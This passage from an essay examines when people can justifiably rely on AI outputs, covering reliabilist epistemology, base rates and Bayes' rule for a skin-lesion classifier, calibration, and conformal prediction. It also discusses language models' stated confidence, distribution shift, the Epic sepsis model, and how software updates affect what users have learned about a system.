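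Humphreys also objects that one terrible mistake can be enough to stop us calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software included a module that had worked well on Ariane 4 but could not store the new rocket's larger velocity values. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that serious errors like this occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing.

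An indicator is inadequate if it holds only in certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing masks. Durán recommends suspending belief in its reliability from then until the masks come off or the developers fix the program. An indicator is incorrect if it never supported the conclusion, as with the accuracy score in the case of the criminal faces.

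Missing indicators are harder to deal with. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked whether the program distinguished pets' prescriptions from their owners'. Durán accepts that such gaps are hard to find in advance. He suggests letting the relevant community overrule the other indicators after debating a system's outputs, which could protect later patients but not the first one wrongly flagged.

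Durán's indicators therefore answer part of Duede's argument. They give a user reasons to believe the output beyond a test score, and some of those reasons concern where the system is likely to fail. But Durán doesn't say how much weight to give each indicator or what to do when they conflict. Suppose the doctor's software has excellent accuracy in the manufacturer's tests, but no independent group has examined it. She can use the theory to see that independent examination is missing, but not to decide whether she may believe the output anyway.

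### Alvarado's objections

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three difficulties for the theory. One is how the things that supposedly make a system reliable can justify believing its results. For instance, competent teams often produce good software, but they can also produce a bad classifier. A team's competence is evidence about its classifier, but it doesn't make it true that a particular mole is malignant.

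Another objection is that some internal features of a system may be essential to its reliability, and someone who looks only at external evidence would miss them. A reliabilist can answer that these features show up in the system's performance, but Duede points out that models with equal scores may differ in ways that matter later.

Alvarado's remaining objection is that the system's errors are opaque. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, says that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". This matters to a user even if she knows the error rate. Two classifiers might each miss one melanoma in five. If the developers know that the first nearly always fails when hair covers the mole, the doctor can shave the skin or ignore the output in those cases. If nobody knows what the second one's mistakes have in common, she has to be equally suspicious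 of every mole it clears. Researchers might discover the hair problem by testing, without looking inside the classifier, but they would have to think of testing for it.

Schmidt and Blatt accept that some internal information is necessary. They suggest that developers give independent certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This is far less than a full explanation of each output, and developers could provide it for an opaque system.

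### Which process has to be reliable?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists hold that an account of justification must mention the reliability of the process responsible for the belief. But the process that put "malignant, 80%" on the doctor's screen can be described in many ways, such as "this model", "this model on this hospital's patients" or "this model as this doctor reads it", and each may have a different reliability. The classifier that Miller and colleagues tested caught a much smaller share of melanomas in Australia than in studies elsewhere, so the question of how reliable "the classifier" is remains unclear until we specify how and where it is used.

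Philosophers call this the generality problem. Baker-Hytch's *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* quotes Timothy Williamson, who asks how similar other processes must be to "count towards reliability". If we describe the process broadly, as "using a computer", we include cases that have nothing to do with moles. A description that covers only this mole on this afternoon makes the process either 100% or 0% reliable. Every true belief would then be justified, including the lucky guesses that the theory was supposed to rule out.

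A user should presumably include whatever is known to affect the error rate, such as the camera and the kind of patient. But each detail she adds leaves fewer cases to learn from. Suppose the software was right about 90% of 5,000 lesions, but about only 14 of the 20 that came from patients like hers. If it were right 90% of the time for such patients, it would do that badly in only about one in a hundred samples of 20. She therefore has good reason not to rely on the 90% figure, but 20 cases are too few to give her a precise replacement, since they are compatible with a true figure from about 46% to 88%.

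This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because a reliabilist who wants justification to depend on the facts alone still has to say which process counts. The problem is less serious for Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism, which requires people to give reasons. The doctor can explain why she chose one description over another, and a colleague can argue that she left out something important.

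### The user as part of the process

Durán and Formanek's definition is about a person's belief, but it treats the computation as the process that produces that belief. Schmidt and Blatt think this is the wrong process because it leaves out the user's interpretation of the output, which is where the two operators reading "door, 100%" differed. They distinguish "computer reliability", which is how often the outputs are correct, from "human-computer reliability", which is how often people who use the system end up with true beliefs. In their revised theory, a belief is justified only if the whole process, including the user's interpretation, is reliable.

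One of their examples is a rescue robot that draws a map of radiation for the police. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, and may not show contamination from other sources, such as a laboratory spill. An officer who doesn't know this may conclude from a clear map that the room is safe, when the map is evidence only that there are no radioactive solids nearby. Durán has since agreed, in a footnote, that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people use it, but Schmidt and Blatt point out that he doesn't develop the consequences.

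For a yes-or-no question, the relationship between the two kinds of reliability is simple:

P(user's belief is true) = P(output is right) × P(user accepts it, if right) + P(output is wrong) × P(user rejects it, if wrong)

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time. A user who accepts 80% of its correct outputs and rejects 30% of its mistakes will have a true belief in 75% of cases, which is worse than the software alone. A user who accepts 98% of its correct outputs and rejects half of its mistakes will have a true belief in about 93% of cases, which is better.

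Bean and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability for language models in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models.

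| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used the models did no better than the control group on either question. Whether a diagnosis is well supported therefore depends on which process we assess. A diagnosis from the model alone looks well supported, but a member of the public who consults the model is more likely to end up with a wrong diagnosis than a right one.

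These results support Schmidt and Blatt's revision but suggest that it should go further. Schmidt and Blatt concentrate on what happens after the user sees the output. In some of the study's conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the person left it out of the final answer. In others, the problem arose earlier, because people often didn't give the models the details they needed. A chatbot's user helps determine the output, whereas the doctor with her dermatoscope mainly has to take a good photograph.

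The participants were responding to written descriptions and weren't ill, which may have affected how carefully they questioned the models. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Greater medical knowledge could have improved the advice about care but would have made little difference to the diagnoses, since the models alone already identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. A newer model might do better by asking for the missing details, but only another test with real users could show how much that helps.

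The generality problem applies here too, because the figures are averages over many kinds of user. A nurse who describes every symptom and checks that she has understood the reply is using a different process from someone who types one vague sentence. The nurse may be right more than a third of the time, but she shouldn't assume that she will be right 95% of the time.

The most relevant published evidence for the family doctor would come from a study of physicians using the software, like DERM-SUCCESS, but even those results are averages over many physicians. If she records her own conclusion about each mole alongside the software's output, she can begin to learn whether her reading of the output makes the process more or less reliable.

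## How likely is this one output to be right?

Suppose a careful, independent study found that the family doctor's software flagged 90% of malignant lesions and cleared 90% of harmless ones. The software has now flagged her patient's mole. The probability that the mole is malignant could still be far lower than 90%.

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the software flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. Researchers measure both on lesions whose diagnosis they already know. The doctor doesn't know the diagnosis, so to work out how likely the software's output is to be right, she also needs the base rate, which is the share of malignant lesions among those she uses the software on.

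### From a track record to a probability

Imagine 1,000 lesions in a practice where 2% are malignant. The software flags 18 of the 20 malignant lesions, but it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged lesions are malignant, or about 16%. The same software does much better in a clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant:

| Out of 1,000 lesions | 2% malignant | 20% malignant |
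|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions flagged | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| "Malignant" outputs that are right | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| "Benign" outputs that are right | 882 of 884 (99.8%) | 720 of 740 (97%) |

The general formula is Bayes' rule. The probability that a flagged lesion is malignant is the share of all lesions that are both malignant and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. A lesion can be flagged in two ways, correctly or by mistake, so:

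P(malignant, given a "malignant" output) = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With a base rate of 2%, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

The calculation is easier with odds. In the first practice, the base rate gives odds of malignancy of 1 to 49 before the doctor sees the output. A "malignant" output multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. Here the ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), or 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 49, which is again a probability of about 16%.

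A "benign" output in the first practice is right 99.8% of the time, but a doctor who called every lesion benign would be right 98% of the time. The output is still useful because it lowers the estimated chance of malignancy from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 440.

A manufacturer could truthfully describe this software as "90% accurate" in both places, because 900 of every 1,000 outputs are right. But a doctor can't work out from that figure how far to believe either output, or which mistakes the software makes. Software with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.5% would also be 90% accurate in the clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant. Its "malignant" outputs would be right about 86% of the time rather than 69%, but it would miss four melanomas in ten. In the practice where 2% are malignant, a program that returned "benign" for every photograph would be 98% accurate.

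The round figures in this example slightly overstate accuracy. *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* pools many studies and reports an average sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. With those values, a "malignant" output would be right about 9% of the time at the lower base rate and 55% at the higher one.

Results from real clinics show the same effect. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* describes a system that assesses skin lesions remotely in a British service. It caught 94% of cancers and cleared 73.3% of the lesions that weren't cancer, yet only 24.6% of the lesions it flagged were cancer. Of the lesions it cleared, 99.2% were free of cancer. These figures imply that about one lesion in twelve was cancerous.

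The classifier that Miller and colleagues tested in Australia had a higher share of correct alarms than the British system, 37.8%, although it was much worse at telling lesions apart. Its share was higher because 114 of the 373 lesions, or 31%, were melanomas. Flagging a lesion raised the probability of melanoma only from 31% to 38%, and nearly a quarter of the lesions it cleared were melanomas. The two systems are not directly comparable, because the British one was looking for several kinds of skin cancer and the Australian one only for melanoma, but someone who compared only their shares of correct alarms would choose the wrong product.

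The doctor may not know her base rate, which will be much lower if she photographs every mole than if she photographs only those that worry her. She can try several values. With the 90% figures, a "malignant" output is right about 32% of the time if 5% of such moles are malignant, and 50% of the time if 10% are. Her patient's mole has darkened over the summer, which is a reason to use a higher base rate, since a single photograph doesn't show the change. An irregular border is a weaker reason, because the software has probably already taken it into account and she would be counting it twice.

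All this assumes that the sensitivity and specificity are known and are the same in her practice as in the study, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

### Confidence scores and calibration

The doctor's screen shows "malignant, 80%". The last step in a typical classifier converts its internal numbers into scores that add up to 100%. These scores look like probabilities, but nothing in that step ensures that 80% of the lesions with a malignancy score of 80% are malignant. The software is calibrated if the percentage of lesions that are malignant at each score matches that score.

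To check this, researchers group past outputs by score and count how many lesions in each group were malignant. The following figures are invented:

| Score for "malignant" | All patients | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |
| 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| 80% | 80 of 100 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |

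For all patients together, this software is perfectly calibrated. If the doctor knew nothing else about her patient and her practice was like the one in the table, she could take the 80% at face value. She shouldn't also apply Bayes' rule, because a calibrated score already includes the base rate.

But the score is too high for younger patients and too low for older ones, and these errors cancel out in the first column. This could easily happen if the software uses only the photograph and malignancy is more common in older people. A doctor whose patient is 35 should use the column for under-50s, where 60% of the lesions with this score were malignant. But that group had only 30 lesions, so the 60% is a rough estimate.

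A score can also be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose the software is calibrated in a clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant, which is odds of 1 to 4. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the photograph has multiplied the odds by 16. In a practice where only 2% of lesions are malignant, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same photograph should bring them to 16 to 49. A doctor there should read a score of 80% as about 25%, provided that malignant and harmless lesions look the same in both places.

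Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. They call the ability to do this discrimination. A common measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if the scores are useless and 1 if they separate right from wrong perfectly.

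Yona and colleagues report typical values between 0.70 and 0.85 for language models answering factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a value of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5%, a user would have to discard the answers the model was least confident in, including 52% of the right ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for attaching a guarantee to outputs without knowing how the system produces them. It returns a set of possible answers rather than a single one, and the set is usually larger when the case is harder. In the simplest version, with software that distinguishes nine kinds of lesion and a target of 90%, it works like this:

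1. Researchers set aside 999 lesions with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.
2. They run the software on each one and record how badly the output fitted the truth. A simple measure of this misfit is 100% minus the score that the correct diagnosis received.
3. They sort the 999 misfits from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the threshold. Suppose it is 85%.
4. For a new lesion, the software returns every diagnosis whose misfit would be no more than 85%, which means every diagnosis with a score of at least 15%.

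If the scores for the new lesion were 60% for melanoma, 30% for an ordinary mole and less than 15% for everything else, the set would be "melanoma or ordinary mole".

If the new lesion comes from the same source as the other 999, its misfit is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds even for poor software, but its sets will tend to be too large to be of much use.

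*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls this marginal coverage, meaning that the 90% is an average over all the data, including the lesions researchers happened to set aside. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an unlucky choice of those lesions could produce a threshold that fails for most future patients. Coverage can also vary between types of lesion. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of common lesions but only 45% of rare ones, and one lesion in ten is rare, the average is still 90%.

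If 2% of lesions are melanomas, the sets could leave out the correct diagnosis for every melanoma and still be right for 90% of lesions overall, provided they were right for 92% of the others. Researchers who have enough confirmed melanomas can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so that the sets include "melanoma" for about 90% of melanomas.

Even that doesn't give the doctor the probability she wants. The software in the first example always returned a single diagnosis, which counts as a set with one member. It was right for 90% of malignant lesions and 90% of harmless ones, so it had 90% coverage for each class and overall. But in the practice with the low base rate, only 16% of its "malignant" outputs were right. Coverage for a class, like sensitivity, is measured among lesions with the same true diagnosis, not among those given the same output. A user who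 sees "90% guaranteed" beside a set containing only "malignant" can therefore still mistake 90% for the probability that the lesion is malignant.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the data. Roughly, this is because nobody has a collection of past lesions identical to this one, so the records support a conclusion about it only if we assume that similar lesions tend to have similar diagnoses. Weaker guarantees are possible, such as one for a large group of patients that researchers specify in advance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software for measuring how far a method falls short of the ideal, so a user can ask whether anyone has measured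 this.

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, assess a single output more directly, by checking it against the training examples that the network represents in nearly the same way as the new case. If all of these examples have the predicted diagnosis, the program adds "I know" to its output. If their diagnoses conflict, it adds "I may know", and if there are no close examples, it adds "I don't know".

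Labeling each output "I know" or "I don't know" would be useful to the doctor, especially when a lesion is unlike anything in the training data. But a melanoma that closely resembles hundreds of harmless moles could still be labeled "benign" and "I know". To find out how often that happens, someone would have to count the mistakes among past "I know" outputs, which would give another average, though over a narrower group of cases.

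### The confidence that language models state

A chatbot will also give a percentage if the user asks for one. It produces this number as text, like the rest of its answer. Several studies from 2026 compare such numbers with how often the answers are right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on general knowledge, science, logic and reading. The models also guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and age would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be correct to within a certain number of years. Because official life tables give the true probabilities, the researchers could vary the task's difficulty without changing anything else about it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit from the company Toryx, includes a quiz on reading charts. *Frontier vision-language models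 have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) had models tell real photographs of faces from artificial ones.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then tried to settle them. The researchers removed the conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

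| Task | System | Average stated confidence | Right or solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions of several kinds | 11 models | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 11 models | 34% | 10% | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 11 models | 81% | 92% | Michael and colleagues |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | Sánchez |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% | Sánchez |
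| Spotting artificial portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 93% | Kim and colleagues |
| Settling open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

Overconfidence is common but not universal. Michael and colleagues found that it was greatest on hard tasks and turned into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. They attribute this to stated confidence changing less than accuracy as a task gets harder. If so, a user should discount high stated confidence most on difficult questions, though a layperson may not know which questions are difficult for the model.

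The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models, as the two rows on chart reading show. A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its stated confidence is reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were right about 69% of the time, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude.

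Calibration shows signs of improving. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were overconfident, some by more than 20 points, while the best of those released in July were nearly calibrated. But this was one narrow task with two possible answers. The results for the conjectures come from a version of one of the July models, so good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to every other. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) similarly reports that two of its models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but all of them were overconfident when making predictions.

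The experiment with the conjectures probably exaggerates the problem. The model chose conjectures it thought it had a good chance of settling, and this kind of selection tends to favor overestimates. Predicting whether it would find a proof is also a different task from judging an answer it had already given. The forecasts were still informative, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

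In other cases, a model's confidence ratings contain almost no information about whether its answers are right. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports results from the Chinese nursing licence examination, where models rated their confidence out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave ratings of eight or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so a high rating multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.05.

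Calibration also varies between subgroups of medical questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The result for skin is encouraging for a doctor asking about moles, although these were multiple-choice questions for students, and Boie and colleagues did not control for their difficulty.

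*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven languages and found that models were best calibrated in English. Among the ways of measuring confidence that it compared, the percentages that models stated were the least well calibrated, and phrases such as "fairly sure" did somewhat better. The best measure was the probability that the model assigns internally to each possible answer as it generates text, which most chatbot users never see. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that the numbers they state largely fail to reflect it.

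### How people read a model's confidence

Most people don't ask for a percentage and instead judge from the answer how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions that most participants couldn't have answered alone, and others were trivia questions that they weren't allowed to look up. The researchers then compared the participants' estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

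The participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants believed longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them pick out the right answers. They also rated answers as less likely to be right after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

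The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. All are now old, and current models may express doubt more accurately, but people's reactions to length and tone have presumably changed less. Wording also conveys probability imprecisely. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research finding that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Percentages avoid this problem, but the review notes that people can find them hard to interpret and act on.

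A regular user can work out how often a chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right, at least for questions whose answers she can later check. If 35 of the last 50 answers with that label were right, she should treat the next one on a similar subject as about 70% likely to be right. She should ask for the percentage in the same words each time, since different wording may produce a different number.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give you a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the model's wording to its internal probability did not make participants' final answers more accurate. When they replaced the model's answer with another, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

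## How can a user tell whether the track record applies to the case at hand?

Software that flagged 90% of malignant lesions in a study may flag far fewer in a family doctor's practice. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give two conditions under which a test is a good guide to later performance. The test must include enough cases, and the cases in use must follow the same probability distribution as the test cases, as if both were drawn at random from one pool of patients. The second condition never holds exactly, because the doctor has different patients, a different camera and her own way of choosing which moles to photograph. She has to judge whether these differences are large enough to matter.

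### Why test results may not carry over

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three ways it can arise in medicine, even when the AI system itself stays the same. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the same information reaches the system in a different format. The local population may change, for example when wealthier people move into a poor area and bring different patterns of disease. People may also behave differently, for example when a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis and many more patients come in to ask about it.

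When only the base rate changes, the doctor can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The correction is harder when the malignant lesions themselves are different. Suppose the software catches 95% of thick melanomas and 60% of thin ones. In a hospital study where 80% of the melanomas were thick, it would catch 88% overall. In a family practice where patients come in earlier and only 30% are thick, it would catch about 70%. The hospital's overall figure is too high for the practice, even though the software catches the same share of each kind of melanoma in both places. The doctor can work out a better estimate only if the researchers reported results for thick and thin melanomas separately.

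A system may also have learned to rely on something that has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose the training photographs came from a hospital where dermatologists drew an ink ring around suspicious moles. A classifier could do very well by detecting ink. If the developers took their test photographs from the same hospital, those would have rings too, and the test would not expose the problem. In the family doctor's practice, where nobody marks suspicious moles, the classifier would miss melanomas that it would have caught in the hospital. Huang and Grote mention reliance on such confounding information as one reason models that do extremely well in training then fail in the real world.

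Even a classifier that uses only genuine signs of melanoma can be less accurate in a doctor's practice than it was in testing. Machine-learning researchers call the cause underspecification, which means that the training data and the test don't settle which of several possible models is the right one. Suppose that melanomas in the training photographs nearly always have both an irregular border and uneven colour. One model relies mainly on the border, and another on the colour. Both get 90% of the test photographs right, so the developers have no reason to prefer either. But the doctor's camera makes colours look more uniform, so in her practice the colour model gets 70% right, while the border model still gets about 90%.

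This possibility underlies Duede's objection to relying on test scores, but a different kind of test could distinguish the two models. If researchers think to alter the colours in the photographs but not the borders, only the colour model's outputs will change.

A doctor using software to assess a mole can do a crude check by photographing it several times, in different light and at slightly different angles. If the software's score jumps between 30% and 80%, something other than the mole is affecting it, and she shouldn't rely on either number. A steady score is much weaker evidence that she can rely on it, since software can be consistently wrong.

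### The Epic sepsis model

One track record that did not carry over belonged to a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to American hospitals, released the model in 2018 to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the test.

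Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. To see whether the model could have warned clinicians in time, they excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without it between 76% and 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

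The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each person. Alerts are most useful for patients whose doctors have not acted in time, but of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received prompt antibiotics.

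Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis differently. The company had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that a model developed this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but largely because a doctor already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from an alert at that point. Epic's figures were therefore good evidence of how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, but not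 of whether it would help a hospital find cases earlier or find the ones its clinicians missed.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the ranking figure ranged from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different technique and which each hospital group can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, and its ranking figures were close to or above the 83% to 86% that Epic had found. But the sites differed a good deal:

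| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis patient ranked above non-sepsis patient | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of tested cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

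If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. All four sites had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so these results don't show how well it works in a hospital that hasn't done so.

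*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version, which ran for over five months at a group of hospitals in Massachusetts with its scores hidden from doctors. The paper compares the same predictions with three established definitions of sepsis, and the ranking figure was 94%, 89% or 85%, depending on the definition.

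The figure also depended on which patients were counted. It was only 75% for people admitted to hospital through the emergency department, under the same definition that gave 89% overall. About two thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model can improve its average by giving them low scores, but that doesn't help a doctor decide which of her admitted patients is in danger.

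Wong and colleagues, citing figures from Epic, report that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version by August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the first. A nurse who hears that "the Epic sepsis model" did well in a recent study therefore needs to find out which version her hospital has.

### When the software changes

Developers often deal with distribution shift by updating a system with newer data. Hatherley argues that this creates a problem he calls update opacity. It occurs when experts can't tell, by inspecting a system, why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. She can't assume the later one is better, because new training data can make a system less accurate. Even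 presenting the same data in a different order can change the result substantially.

Two copies of a system can also become different if two hospitals update them separately. A doctor who works at both might then get different diagnoses for the same findings.

People who work with a system gradually learn when to rely on it. Hatherley's main worry is that an update can make that knowledge out of date. He cites 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system did much worse after an update until they had learned how the new version behaved.

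This can happen even when the new version is more accurate overall. Suppose the doctor has found her software to be right about 95% of moles on the trunk but only 60% of moles on the feet. She believes its outputs about trunk moles and sends patients with foot moles to a dermatologist. An update then makes it right about 90% of trunk moles and 95% of foot moles. If four moles in five are on the trunk, the software's overall accuracy has risen from 88% to 91%, and the manufacturer can truthfully advertise an improvement. But if the doctor keeps relying on it only for trunk moles, she will be wrong about them twice as often.

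Hatherley argues that updates to an AI system differ from changes in a human expert's advice, because a person can explain why her advice is different this time, and her changes affect far fewer decisions than an update to widely used software. This is his reply to the objection that human experts also change their minds, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble when people make them too, as when hospitals' rules on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

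Developers can measure how much of a user's experience with the old version is likely to apply after an update. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The doctor could also ask how often the two versions give the same output on a set of stored photographs. If they agree on 99% of them, accuracy on that set can't have changed by more than one percentage point, and most of her experience is probably still good evidence. But the changes may be concentrated in the cases that matter most. If the set has 1,000 photographs, including 20 of melanomas, the ten outputs that changed could all be for melanomas.

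Chatbot users face the same problem. A company can replace the model behind a familiar name, change its hidden instructions or send some questions to a smaller model, while the page the user types into looks the same. If a user has counted how often a chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right, that count is evidence only about the version that gave those answers. Published studies, like the one by Bean and colleagues, go out of date in the same way.

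A regular user could keep 30 questions from her field, with answers she has checked, and ask them again whenever the version changes. If the old version got 27 right and the new one gets 18, she should stop relying on her earlier experience. Smaller drops are hard to detect this way, because a version whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80% would still have about a one-in-eight chance of getting at least 27 right. Some companies let software developers choose a fixed, dated version of a model, which keeps the old record relevant for as long as that version is available.

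### Can approval or documentation replace the user's own check?

Huang and Grote think it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people affected by a model's decisions to evaluate its reliability, because this takes statistical and technical expertise. They describe a division of labour in which experts test, audit and monitor the model, and the public is assured that the experts have done this properly. Schmidt and Blatt similarly propose independent certifiers.

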